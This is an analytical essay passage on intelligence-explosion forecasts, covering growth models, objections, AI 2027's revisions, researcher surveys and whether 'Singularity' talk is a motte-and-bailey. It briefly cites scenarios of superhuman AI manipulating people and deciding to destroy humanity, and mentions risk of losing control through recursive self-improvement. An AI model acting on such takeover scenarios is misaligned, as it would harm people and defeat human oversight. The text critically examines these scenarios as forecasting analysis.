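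Infinity is also a poor threshold because a measure can reach it when an AI has only become reliable at certain tasks. Suppose engineers measure an AI by how many tasks it completes between mistakes. If its error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to zero, this measure goes from 10 to 100 to infinity. Growth can also matter without reaching infinity. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit ten years of progress into one.

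### Three loops and their delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, say more about which improvements would feed back into AI. Better software alone might be enough for an intelligence explosion. If it isn't, AI might also have to design better chips, or build more of them with the help of robots. Each addition brings a longer delay before the improvements feed back into AI.

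| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and other software | About three months to train a leading model | About 50% | About 13 factors of ten |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | Many months to refit factories and print the chips | About 75% | About 6 more |
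| Full-stack | Software, chip design and the number of chips | Years to build new factories | About 90% | About 5 more, and another 9 with all the sun's energy |

The probabilities apply after AI has taken over the work in question. They exclude obstacles such as regulation and war, much as Chalmers excludes defeaters.

Progress accelerates in their sense if each step in ability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. This happens if doubling the research input more than doubles the output. For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. We can convert these numbers into p if we assume that software quality is proportional to the total research done so far, raised to the power r, and that AI researchers work faster in proportion to software quality. Then p = 2 − 1/r, so an r of 1.2 gives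 a p of about 1.17, which is above the threshold. But the range for r puts p anywhere from −0.5 to about 1.7, which includes both growth that keeps slowing down and growth that blows up. The evidence is therefore compatible with almost any outcome, and odds of about 50 percent for software seem reasonable.

Davidson and colleagues' claim about acceleration is testable. After AI has fully automated its own software research, observers could time the successive steps of progress. If the steps took longer and longer, and regulation was not the cause, a software explosion would not be accelerating. The claim that there will be an "intelligence explosion" is harder to test, because they set no date and decline to say how fast progress must be to qualify. They consider any cutoff fairly arbitrary and would apply the term even to a large one-time speed-up.

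### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would then keep growing exponentially or faster until it was several orders of magnitude above ours.

He begins with the burden of proof, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, is a thousand times higher within eighteen months, and then goes to infinity. The best reply is that growth of this shape has happened before. Ord cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, as in the equation with p = 2. But that growth took most of a million years and then stopped, so the precedent supports the shape of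 the curve much better than the speed.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and firms kept Moore's law going only by spending far more. Davidson and colleagues can answer that their estimates of returns already include this effect, and the semiconductor figures seem to support them. An eighteenfold increase in effort is about four doublings, while chip capacity that doubles every two years doubles about 21 times over the same 43 years. Each doubling of effort thus produced about five doublings of capacity, which is close to the figure that Davidson and colleagues give for computing power per dollar. So declining productivity doesn't by itself rule out acceleration,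 but Thorstad is still right that returns that were high over the past fifty years may not stay high over the next ten factors of ten.

His third objection is that one bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of the work speeds up without limit and the last tenth doesn't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. This is a good argument against growth toward infinity, but a weak one against an intelligence explosion in a looser sense, because a tenfold speedup would still mean a decade of progress every year.

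Physical limits are the fourth. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but replies that human brains are probably nowhere near them. The estimate of 13 factors of ten for software supports his reply, though it is much less certain than the size of an atom.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in Elo rating. Ord replies that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same record shows exponential growth if one measures a program by its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither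 scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, which weakens Thorstad's objection. But it also means that "a thousand times more intelligent" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a scale, which most advocates have not done.

Thorstad also objects to how Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis, which was by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average human, who designed nothing of the kind. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the very beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still couldn't have designed a computer. Both points seem right, but Chalmers doesn't need the thesis to hold forever. Shrinking gains would still produce AI++ if they were large enough at the start,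 and neither philosopher has numbers that show whether they would be.

Together, the objections make sustained growth over many orders of magnitude look doubtful. They are much weaker against a claim such as "ten times faster within five years", which is closer to what recent forecasters have said.

### Kurzweil's dates and the economist's threshold

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He dated the Singularity to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

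These are real forecasts that people can check. Whether the 2029 forecast comes true depends on the rules of the test, because a five-minute chat is much easier to pass than a long interrogation by experts. A machine that could pass for human might not be able to improve itself, so success in 2029 would be only weak evidence for the 2045 forecast. That forecast is harder to check because its important part, a profound change in human life, is difficult to measure. Kurzweil's factor of a billion comes from estimates of computing capacity, and the world could reach that capacity without the change, or see the change with much less computing.

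Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is at least comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term doesn't require superintelligence or a fast transition. Researchers often use economic growth to measure this effect. In a 2021 report for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson asked whether world output would grow by more than 30 percent a year at some time before 2100. At 30 percent, the economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent. The economy Hanson described in 1998, which doubled every two years, would exceed the 30 percent threshold.

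A year of 30 percent growth might only be a recovery from a catastrophe that destroyed half the economy, so the test should also require output to reach a new high. AI could also transform politics or war without producing such growth. That would falsify the economic forecast but not the claim about transformative AI. Thorstad separates the economic claims from the hypothesis he attacks. He finds the economic claims highly contentious but thinks they merit serious consideration.

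### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most detailed scenario is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI employee whose earlier forecast of the years up to 2026 was well regarded, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027, then all research, and becomes superintelligent before the end of the year.

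The authors never thought the scenario was sure to happen in 2027. Lifland said the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and Kokotajlo later said that by publication their timelines extended beyond 2027. A detailed story is almost certain to be false somewhere, so the authors test it by measuring how fast events are moving along the path it describes. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which rose to about 75 percent with later data. At 65 percent, the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029.

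Their forecasts have moved in both directions:

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had done. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported this as a delay, with superintelligence in 2034. The authors replied that the press had misread them, because they had never been confident about 2027.
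- By April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had come forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the world at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They also listed misses. China had apparently not merged its AI projects, as the scenario had it doing by mid-2026, and surveys showed no rise in the public's attention to AI.
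- On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was an outside estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research, which put that speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

In the November forecast, a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could have the best human researchers in the world. This threshold is clear, but no company has to make that choice, so outsiders would have to infer what it would prefer. The authors' estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. If it doesn't, a forecast of 35 percent earns a Brier score of 0.12 and one of 65 percent earns 0.42, where lower is better. A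 single miss would therefore count much more against the higher forecasts than the lower ones, but it wouldn't refute any of them.

Revising a forecast often is good practice, but it makes the forecast harder to judge unless someone scores every version from the day it appeared. The December 2025 dates and the November 2026 dates can't both be good forecasts of the same event. In August the authors also stated for the first time that all their dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, so the forecast would go untested if a government slowed AI down.

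Early results don't show which camp is right either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on the 2025 questions. They disagree mainly about what happens once AI does most of the research, which the 2025 results can't test.

### A question for AI researchers

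In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 15 percent of those they contacted. They asked a random subset how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct", and 299 people answered. The argument was that if AI does "nearly all research and development", its improvements will speed up technology, including AI itself, and that in under five years this feedback "could" make technology advance more than ten times as fast.

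AI Impacts gives the full breakdown, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) has the answers to the same question from 2016.

| Is the argument broadly correct? | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

Opinion hardly changed over seven years, though AI changed enormously. Other respondents, who answered a question with a firmer deadline, gave a median 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80 percent chance that it would within thirty years.

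The first question is weaker than it looks because of the word "could". A researcher who thinks the loop could produce a tenfold speed-up but probably won't might still call the argument broadly correct. Small changes in wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach even odds for every occupation until 2116, although the two are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers aren't an accurate guide. The answers are better evidence of what researchers in 2023 found plausible than of what will happen.

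Such numbers are easy to misdescribe. *Introducing LEAP* covers another survey, of a panel of AI experts. It first reported a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The 23 percent was the experts' estimate of what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality, and the organizers later corrected the wording.

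### What would count against each claim

| Claim | Evidence against it, and when | What could excuse a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | At the end of 2029, expert judges can still reliably pick out every machine | Disagreement over how long and how hard the test should be |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity in 2045 | At the end of 2045, that year's new machines fall far short of a billion times all human intelligence in 2005, or life is much as it was | No agreed measure of intelligence or of "profound" change |
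| Explosive economic growth | World output has not grown by 30 percent to a new high in any year before 2100 | Official statistics that miss much of what AI produces |
| AI 2027 as published | At the end of 2027, no AI is superintelligent | The authors considered later dates likely too |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | At the end of 2027, every leading company would still choose top human researchers over AI | A deliberate slowdown |
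| The argument in the researcher survey | Five years after AI takes over nearly all research, technology advances less than ten times as fast | The word "could", and no standard measure of technological progress |

None of these claims requires the future to be unpredictable. Chalmers explicitly sets aside the sense of "singularity" that involves unpredictable consequences, and the growth equation is a forecast. AI 2027 goes furthest, since it describes month by month what superhuman machines would do. If Vinge's strong unknowability is true, AI 2027 could be right about when such machines arrive, but its later chapters would have no basis.

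Some researchers include unpredictability in the definition. For its interviews, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defined an intelligence explosion as growth in AI capabilities "beyond our comprehension". Under that definition, a thousandfold improvement in a year would not count if people understood how it had happened. This condition makes the claim harder to satisfy and much harder to check.

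If the dated forecasts come true, they will count against the idea of a prediction horizon. Suppose machines overtake researchers in 2027, world output starts to double every two or three years, and Kurzweil's curves hold until 2045. Several of the boldest claims about the Singularity would then be right, and people would have predicted the world after superintelligence decades in advance.

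## Is the Singularity a motte-and-bailey?

Defining the Singularity as a change nobody can foresee, and then saying that it will come in 2045, seems inconsistent. Critics call a related habit a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker makes a bold claim, defends only a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenge has passed. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the name with quite different opponents in mind.

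### The castle

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel (2005) describes five rhetorical devices he found in postmodernist writing, including one named after the motte-and-bailey, a type of medieval castle. The motte is a mound with a stone tower on it, dark and damp but very hard to capture. The bailey is the pleasant land around the mound, protected by little more than a ditch. The owners live in the bailey, retreat to the tower when a strong enemy attacks, and return when the enemy gives up. In an argument, the bailey is the exciting claim the speaker wants to hold, and the motte is a dull claim that is hard to refute.

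The simplest case is what Shackel calls a Troll's Truism, a slightly ambiguous sentence that is trivially true in one sense and exciting but false in another. One of his later examples is "Morality is socially constructed." It sounds like a claim that nothing is really right or wrong, but a speaker who is challenged can say it only means that people get their beliefs about right and wrong from society.

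Shackel exposes the trick by replacing the ambiguous word with the speaker's own definition. He takes a passage in which Michel Foucault writes that truth is already power, and replaces each use of "truth" with Foucault's definition, roughly a system of procedures for producing statements. The passage then becomes a fairly ordinary remark about institutions.

In 2014 Shackel returned to the subject on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, because people had started to call the motte-and-bailey a fallacy. He wrote that, strictly speaking, it isn't one, because a fallacy is a bad argument and a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims. It isn't always equivocation either, because someone can move between two claims without using any word in two senses. But such a doctrine makes it easy to commit fallacies, the crudest being "Motte, therefore Bailey".

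A short calculation shows how weak that argument is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 95 percent chance that future technology will be very hard to foresee and a 10 percent chance of an intelligence explosion. Suppose also that an explosion would certainly make technology hard to foresee, which is the assumption most favorable to the argument. If this person becomes sure of the modest claim, that technology will be hard to foresee, their probability of an explosion should rise to 0.10/0.95, or about 10.5 percent. If they had given the modest claim only a 20 percent chance beforehand, it would have risen to 0.10/0.20, or 50 percent. A claim that almost everyone already accepts is therefore easy to defend but gives little support to bolder claims.

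### Who makes the charge?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander did the most to spread Shackel's idea, and he applied it to the Singularity. The last of six examples in his Slate Star Codex post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) is about "singularitarians", people who expect the Singularity and usually welcome it. Alexander wrote that they predict it with certainty because they define it as a time when technology has become "impossible to imagine", and hardly anyone would deny that technology will get very strange. But the rest of the time, he wrote, they use the word to mean an intelligence explosion, which is far less certain.

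The essay doesn't name or quote anyone who had done this. In the comments, Yudkowsky challenged readers to find a case in his own writing and asked for "paired quotes" in which the same person made both the modest claim and the bold one. He recalled an argument in which Robin Hanson denied that there would be an intelligence explosion but allowed that Yudkowsky's work might still deserve funding, because there was some chance of one. Yudkowsky had replied that he wasn't claiming a tiny chance, which meant keeping to the bold claim (Shackel's bailey) when Hanson had offered him the modest one (the motte).

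Alexander answered that the example about singularitarians was a complaint he had heard from other people. He vaguely remembered seeing such behavior but had saved no links, and he had never seen Yudkowsky do it. He thought he had probably done "the singularity one" himself without realizing it. The essay that made the charge famous is therefore rather weak evidence that the charge is true.

In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), the writer Venkatesh Rao also uses the label, but for AGI, which he calls a leap of faith "that a series of mottes will converge to a bailey". Each advance in AI is real and easy to defend, and believers expect the advances to add up to a general intelligence. Rao compares this to expecting better and better airplanes to turn into a time machine. This version involves no retreat to a safer claim, so it is closer to "Motte, therefore Bailey" than to Shackel's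 motte-and-bailey. The comparison also leaves out the feature that most advocates rely on, which is that AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, whereas airplanes don't help design their successors.

Explicit uses of the label are otherwise rare, and the clearest ones concern nearby debates about AI risk:

- *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a post from late 2025 on the forum LessWrong, discusses campaigns against building superintelligence. The policy analyst Dean Ball had worried that a simple public statement on the subject was the prelude to a demand for a global monopoly over the technology.
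- *Levels of Doom* applies it to people who fear human extinction but frame their arguments as being about existential risk, a category that also includes humanity surviving without power over its future.

So of these four uses, only Alexander's is about the word "singularity" and the people who use it.

Several other critics describe something similar without the label. *The Heuristics of the Hyperhuman* (Neumann, 2013) defines the Singularity as the creation of a superintelligence so far beyond us that we can't fathom what will happen afterwards. One reader asked how, in that case, people like Kurzweil could make predictions at all. World of Weird Things' *the subtle love-hate relationship with ray kurzweil* (2010) complains that when a critic attacked Kurzweil's forecasts, the movement's spokesmen politely offered a more realistic estimate and recommended more sober thinkers.

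The futurist Mike Treder was a milder critic, since he expected some discontinuity driven by intelligence, probably before 2100. In *Singing the Singularity* (2009), he objects that singularitarians call the event desirable while admitting great uncertainty about it. The two claims are inconsistent if singularitarians believe nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity. If they believe only that this world is hard to foresee, they can still think it will probably be good, but they need a reason.

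deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, makes a complaint about testing. Nobody has defined the Singularity clearly enough to say when it is happening, so nobody can show that a prediction of it was wrong, and this "wiggle room" lets people make grander claims. That is a fair description of the bare word. It is not a fair description of every claim made under it, because Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 and the AI Futures Project's forecasts name events and dates.

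Critics have since made the same complaint about newer terms. Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, observes that people treat AGI as one clear thing until asked to define it, then give answers that differ in the details. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, finds definitions ranging from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. Such a wide range makes a motte-and-bailey possible, but people can disagree about a definition without any of them switching between two.

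### Three pairs of claims

The critics have at least three different moves in mind, and each needs separate evidence.

| Modest claim | Bold claim | What the modest claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Future technology will be hard to foresee. | There will be an intelligence explosion, or a Singularity in 2045. | What will cause the change, and when |
| The world after superintelligence will be less understandable than past advances were. | That world is unknowable. | How much people could still forecast |
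| AI helps people to build better AI. | AI improves itself in a runaway process. | Whether the gains keep growing, and whether people remain necessary |

Unpredictability appears on both sides of this table because it can be a modest claim or an extreme one. Calling the future "hard to foresee" is modest compared with giving a dated scenario, since nearly everyone accepts it and it commits the speaker to very little. But the claim that nobody can know anything about the world after superintelligence is extreme, and Vinge admitted in 1998 that he had no decisive argument for it.

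This is easy to miss because the two forms sound alike. In Alexander's example, the safe definition is that technology will be "impossible to imagine", and he calls it safe because technology will probably get really weird. Technology can be weird without being impossible to imagine. A person in 1900 would have found the internet very weird, but someone could have explained it to them, and a few writers had already imagined something like it. Alexander's reason supports only the weaker claim, so the motte in his example contains a small motte-and-bailey of its own.

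Treder's essay makes the same slip by quoting two definitions in a row without remarking on the difference between them. The organizers of the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference, wrote of a horizon beyond which present models "may cease to give reliable answers". According to the encyclopedia of Treder's own institute, unenhanced humans "will be unable to predict or even understand" the changes around them. The second definition is much stronger, because it has "will" where the first has "may" and covers understanding as well as prediction.

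### Testing the charge on named texts

Finding two claims under one word isn't enough to establish the charge. A critic should be able to answer yes to three questions:

1. Are the two claims distinct, so that the modest one could be true and the bold one false?
2. Does the same speaker make both?
3. Does the speaker use agreement with the modest claim as support for the bold one, without giving a reason for the extra step?

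A speaker who asserts only the modest claim has no bold claim to retreat from, as one of Alexander's readers pointed out. Giving up a bold claim under criticism and never returning to it is a change of mind, not a motte-and-bailey.

The Singularity Summit looks like a good candidate for a motte-and-bailey. Its organizers came from the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They defined the Singularity modestly, as "an 'event horizon' in the predictability of human technological development" that would follow the creation of strong AI or the enhancement of human intelligence. Treder lists Kurzweil, who had dated the Singularity to 2045, and Yudkowsky, who expected an intelligence explosion, among the speakers for the October 2009 meeting in New York. So a visitor might accept the cautious definition on the website and then hear far bolder claims from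 the speakers.

But the organizers wrote the definition and the speakers made the forecasts. The program also included Hanson, who had spent part of 1998 arguing against Vinge's horizon, and Sandberg, who distinguished nine meanings of the word. The organizers also said that some people considered the Singularity dangerous, undesirable or unlikely. In these statements, neither the organizers nor the speakers argued that the audience should accept an explosion because the future is hard to predict. Using one name for several claims was confusing, but it wasn't a motte-and-bailey.

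George Dvorsky, who chaired the board of Treder's institute, is a better case because he makes both claims himself. In *Hear that?* (2011), he answers critics of the Singularity, "Make no mistake. It's coming." He says the word refers "at best" to a "social event horizon", past which the effects of self-improving AI that exceeds human intelligence become "difficult, if not impossible, to predict". He then sides with Good and describes the Singularity as an intelligence explosion.

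Under Shackel's substitution, which here replaces the word with Dvorsky's definition, "the Singularity is coming" becomes roughly "a point after which the impact of self-improving, superhuman AI is hard to predict is coming". This is hardly more modest than before, because it still says that such AI will arrive. The modest claim is only that if such AI arrives, its effects will be hard to predict. A skeptic could agree with that and still think the AI will never exist. A reader who accepts the definition may therefore feel, mistakenly, that they have also agreed that such AI will arrive.

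The Summit's definition works the same way, since it puts the horizon after the creation of strong AI or enhanced humans. Neither text defines the Singularity only as technology becoming very strange, which is the definition Alexander attacked.

Dvorsky also doesn't use the horizon as evidence for the explosion. He says openly that he is moving from a question to his own answer. His evidence is that machines had beaten the best human players at chess and *Jeopardy!*, and that a robot could play billiards at a high level. He argues that people were building individual systems that would eventually and collectively exceed all human abilities, and that "this can only be described as an intelligence explosion".

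In Good's explosion, machines design better machines. The chess computer didn't help to design the billiards robot, and people could go on building a separate machine for every task without any machine ever improving another. Dvorsky quotes Good's definition in full, but applies Good's name to this slower, more ordinary process and calls the examples the "opening salvo" of the explosion. Dvorsky makes two distinct claims and uses the modest one to support the bold one, with a step missing between them. The essay therefore commits "Motte, therefore Bailey", though with claims about machine ability instead of prediction.

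A smaller problem is that Dvorsky's word "impossible" conflicts with his own forecasts. He predicts that superhuman systems won't reflect on what they do unless someone programs them to, and that they will use factories, robots and manipulated people as their arms and legs. These forecasts fit "difficult to predict" but not "impossible to predict", and the phrase "difficult, if not impossible" lets him mean either.

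Kurzweil is probably the most frequent target of the charge, but it fits him poorly. He defines the Singularity loosely and forecasts it precisely, for 2045, and these are distinct claims. But he supports the date with long series of data on computing power and other technologies, which critics can dispute, rather than asking readers to accept it because they agree that the future will be strange. He also says that he can see past the Singularity, with difficulty, so he doesn't need to fall back on the claim that what follows is unpredictable.

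Vinge moved from strong to mild unknowability under criticism in 1998, then returned to the strong version in 2007. This looks more like the motte-and-bailey that Shackel described, and a critic could supply the paired quotes that Yudkowsky asked for. But Vinge never offered the mild version as a reason to believe the strong one.

**Self-improving AI.** The third pair became topical in 2026. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, discussion of recursive self-improvement surged on social media after Anthropic reported how much AI was helping its engineers. Anthropic said Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before it released a preview of its coding tool, and each person was producing eight times as much code.

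Those figures support the modest claim very well, but they support the bold one only with further assumptions, because more code doesn't necessarily mean better AI. If coding took half the time needed to develop a model, and the other half went no faster, an eightfold gain in coding speed would speed up the whole job by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8. That would be a large gain, but not a runaway unless the next model brought a further gain of similar size or larger.

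Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI's part in the company's work grew from short snippets of code to whole files. It treats "full recursive self-improvement", in which systems can build their own successors, as a separate, further step that might increase the risk of losing control. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* separates the two even more sharply, arguing that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. Neither text gives much support for treating the coding figures as proof of a runaway, as some people on social media may have done.

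This pair also differs from the other two because its modest claim is some evidence for its bold one. An AI that couldn't help with AI research at all would be unlikely to cause runaway progress in it. People can reasonably cite the coding figures as evidence for runaway progress, as long as they say what else would have to be true.

### When different people make the two claims

The most common defense is that critics have combined the statements of people who disagree with one another. One of Alexander's readers called this the "Muhammad Wang fallacy". Muhammad is the most common given name in the world and Wang the most common surname, but it doesn't follow that many people are called Muhammad Wang. Similarly, a movement can contain many people who make the modest claim and many who make the bold one, but few or none who switch between them.

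The comments on Treder's essay show how hard it can be to say who speaks for a movement. Supporters of the Singularity Institute complained that Treder had ignored their careful views and relied on a definition that Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager, ten years earlier, and had since disowned. Another commenter replied that perhaps ten thousand times as many people had learned of the Singularity from Kurzweil as from the institute, and compared the institute's supporters to a tiny sect complaining that a critic of Christianity had overlooked them. The number was a guess, but the point is reasonable, though only if the critic's subject is popular belief rather than the institute's own arguments.

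Shackel thinks the defense fails against his original idea of a motte-and-bailey. He wrote on the Practical Ethics blog that it would work if a motte-and-bailey were a fallacy, since a fallacy needs a single argument. But he argued that people who declare their adherence to a doctrine can be criticized for how the whole doctrine survives, including when some of them assert the bold claims "under the cover provided by others who defend the Motte".

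This is right about declared adherents, but few people now declare themselves singularitarians. Yudkowsky writes on his website that the word has picked up unsavory connotations, and tells readers to "forget the word" before discussing machines smarter than people. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize the wider movement and complain that people who worry about AI safety have no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites them. If there is no common doctrine, Shackel's reply applies to much less.

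Alexander suggested a version of the charge that doesn't require a dishonest speaker or an agreed doctrine. Some people become interested in the Singularity because they accept that future technology will be hard to predict. Once they join the community, they find it mostly discusses a few very specific scenarios. When outsiders attack, members sensibly defend the claim that is easiest to defend. In this way, some people come to believe in the specific scenarios without enough evidence.

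The philosopher Stefan Schubert describes a related process, "hedge drift", that doesn't require a community. Someone makes a careful claim with several qualifications, and the qualifications disappear as other people repeat it. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* quotes Schubert's suggestion that some authors may want this to happen, because the bold version spreads while they can still fall back on the careful one. A commenter on that post defends "mild motte-and-bailey" as a campaign tactic. For example, a broadcaster might put a list of admired people who oppose building superintelligence next to the statement that it might kill everyone, without explaining that some of them don't believe that statement. The commenter objects to falsely saying that they all believe it.

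We can't tell from texts alone whether either process has shaped belief in the Singularity. We would have to ask people what convinced them. There are occasional hints in the texts. One reader praised Dvorsky's essay because the idea that people will lose the ability to predict technology seemed "a pretty solid prediction", but this reader had doubts about the various definitions and didn't go on to endorse an explosion. The version of the charge that blames nobody is more plausible than the one that accuses advocates of trickery, but it is also harder to prove.

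### When the bold claim has its own arguments

Shackel wrote in 2005 that a diagnosis of motte-and-bailey is "invariably fatal", because people then see that the doctrine survived only by switching between a bold claim and a modest one. This would be true if the bold claim had no other support, which one can test by setting the modest claim aside and seeing what support remains.

The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on unpredictability. Good (1965) argues that machines able to design machines would design better ones, and none of Chalmers's premises is about prediction. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly quickly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Their definition doesn't include unpredictability, so they can't retreat to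 it as a motte. Their claims may be wrong, but a critic has to show where the error is. Thorstad has directly attacked the reasoning behind such claims.

Strong unknowability does much worse on this test. Without the mild version, it rests mainly on Vinge's intuition and on comparisons with goldfish and flatworms. If any version of the Singularity depends on a more modest version to seem credible, it is probably this one.

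Fields also normally have both weak and strong theses. An epidemiologist may be certain that a new virus will spread and also estimate, much less confidently, that half of a city will catch it by March. Nobody calls this a motte-and-bailey, because the estimate has its own model and margin of error. Advocates of the Singularity have sometimes been just as careful. The *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of answers about how to make advanced AI safe, begins by separating the intelligence explosion, the event horizon and accelerating change, following Yudkowsky's classification. Someone who wanted to exploit confusion between these ideas would be unlikely to start by separating them.

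In Shackel's image, nobody wants to live in the tower, which suggests that a modest claim is a motte only if the speaker has little use for it except as a defense. "Technology will get weird" fits this description, but mild unknowability doesn't, because it would matter a great deal if people were about to share the world with minds whose progress they understood less well than any earlier change. *Levels of Doom* makes a similar point about existential risk. Refuting the claim that AI will kill everyone does not answer the worry that it will take away humanity's power over its own future, which many people would consider nearly as serious.

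### When critics attack only the extreme version

Alexander described the reverse of the motte-and-bailey, which he called weak-manning. The critic refutes the least defensible version of a view that somebody really holds, then treats the whole view as refuted. He predicted that people who knew both terms would spend their time accusing each other, one side of weak-manning and the other of retreating to the motte.

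Something close to this happened earlier the same year in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate between Dvorsky and the novelist Ramez Naam. Both agree that smarter-than-human machines are possible. Naam objects that a singularity is a division by zero, so the word implies that the graph of intelligence suddenly goes to infinity. A machine twice as smart as a person, he argues, couldn't make itself infinitely smart. Dvorsky replies, "No one is claiming that." He says the idea is a rise to a very high level in a fairly short time, and he is undecided about whether it would happen that fast.

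Naam argues that people who don't mean infinity should stop using the word "Singularity." This is sensible advice about language, and Dvorsky accepts it, saying that the time is right to retire the term. But it doesn't address whether an intelligence explosion could happen. Naam's other arguments do bear on how fast machine intelligence could grow. He argues that many interesting problems yield only steady progress even when computing power grows exponentially, and that drug research has become slower and more expensive over time.

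deBoer's essay has a similar weakness. The scenario it attacks is a long chain in which AI suddenly becomes able to improve itself, becomes superintelligent, acquires intentions and decides to destroy humanity. deBoer is right that every link needs evidence and that the whole chain is less likely than any one link. But a doubtful last link doesn't make the first one doubtful. Machines might improve themselves without wanting to harm anyone, and they might do it over ten years instead of suddenly.

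The computer scientist Scott Aaronson avoided both mistakes. *The Singularity Is Far*, his response to Kurzweil's book, grants that within a century people may have built superintelligent AIs and molecular robots and uploaded their brains to computers. It argues that all this is less likely than many enthusiasts suppose, and that it doesn't excuse anyone from dealing with war, poverty and disease in the meantime. Saying that the future is bound to be strange doesn't rebut him, because he has already accepted that it might be.

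## Had the Singularity begun by 2026, as some AI leaders said?

In 2026 several leaders of AI companies said that the Singularity had begun. On the evidence available in early December, they were wrong if the word means superintelligence or runaway self-improvement by machines that no longer need people. Some of them meant less than that, and they were right by their loosest definitions, mainly because those definitions require so little.

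### Who said it, and when

- **10 June 2025.** "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," wrote Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.
- **January 2026.** Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was its year, as Electrek (2026) reported. On a podcast, according to LaPresse (2026), he called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon".
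- **19 May.** Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's annual conference by saying that people would look back and realize "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". Reece (2026) copied out the passage the next day.
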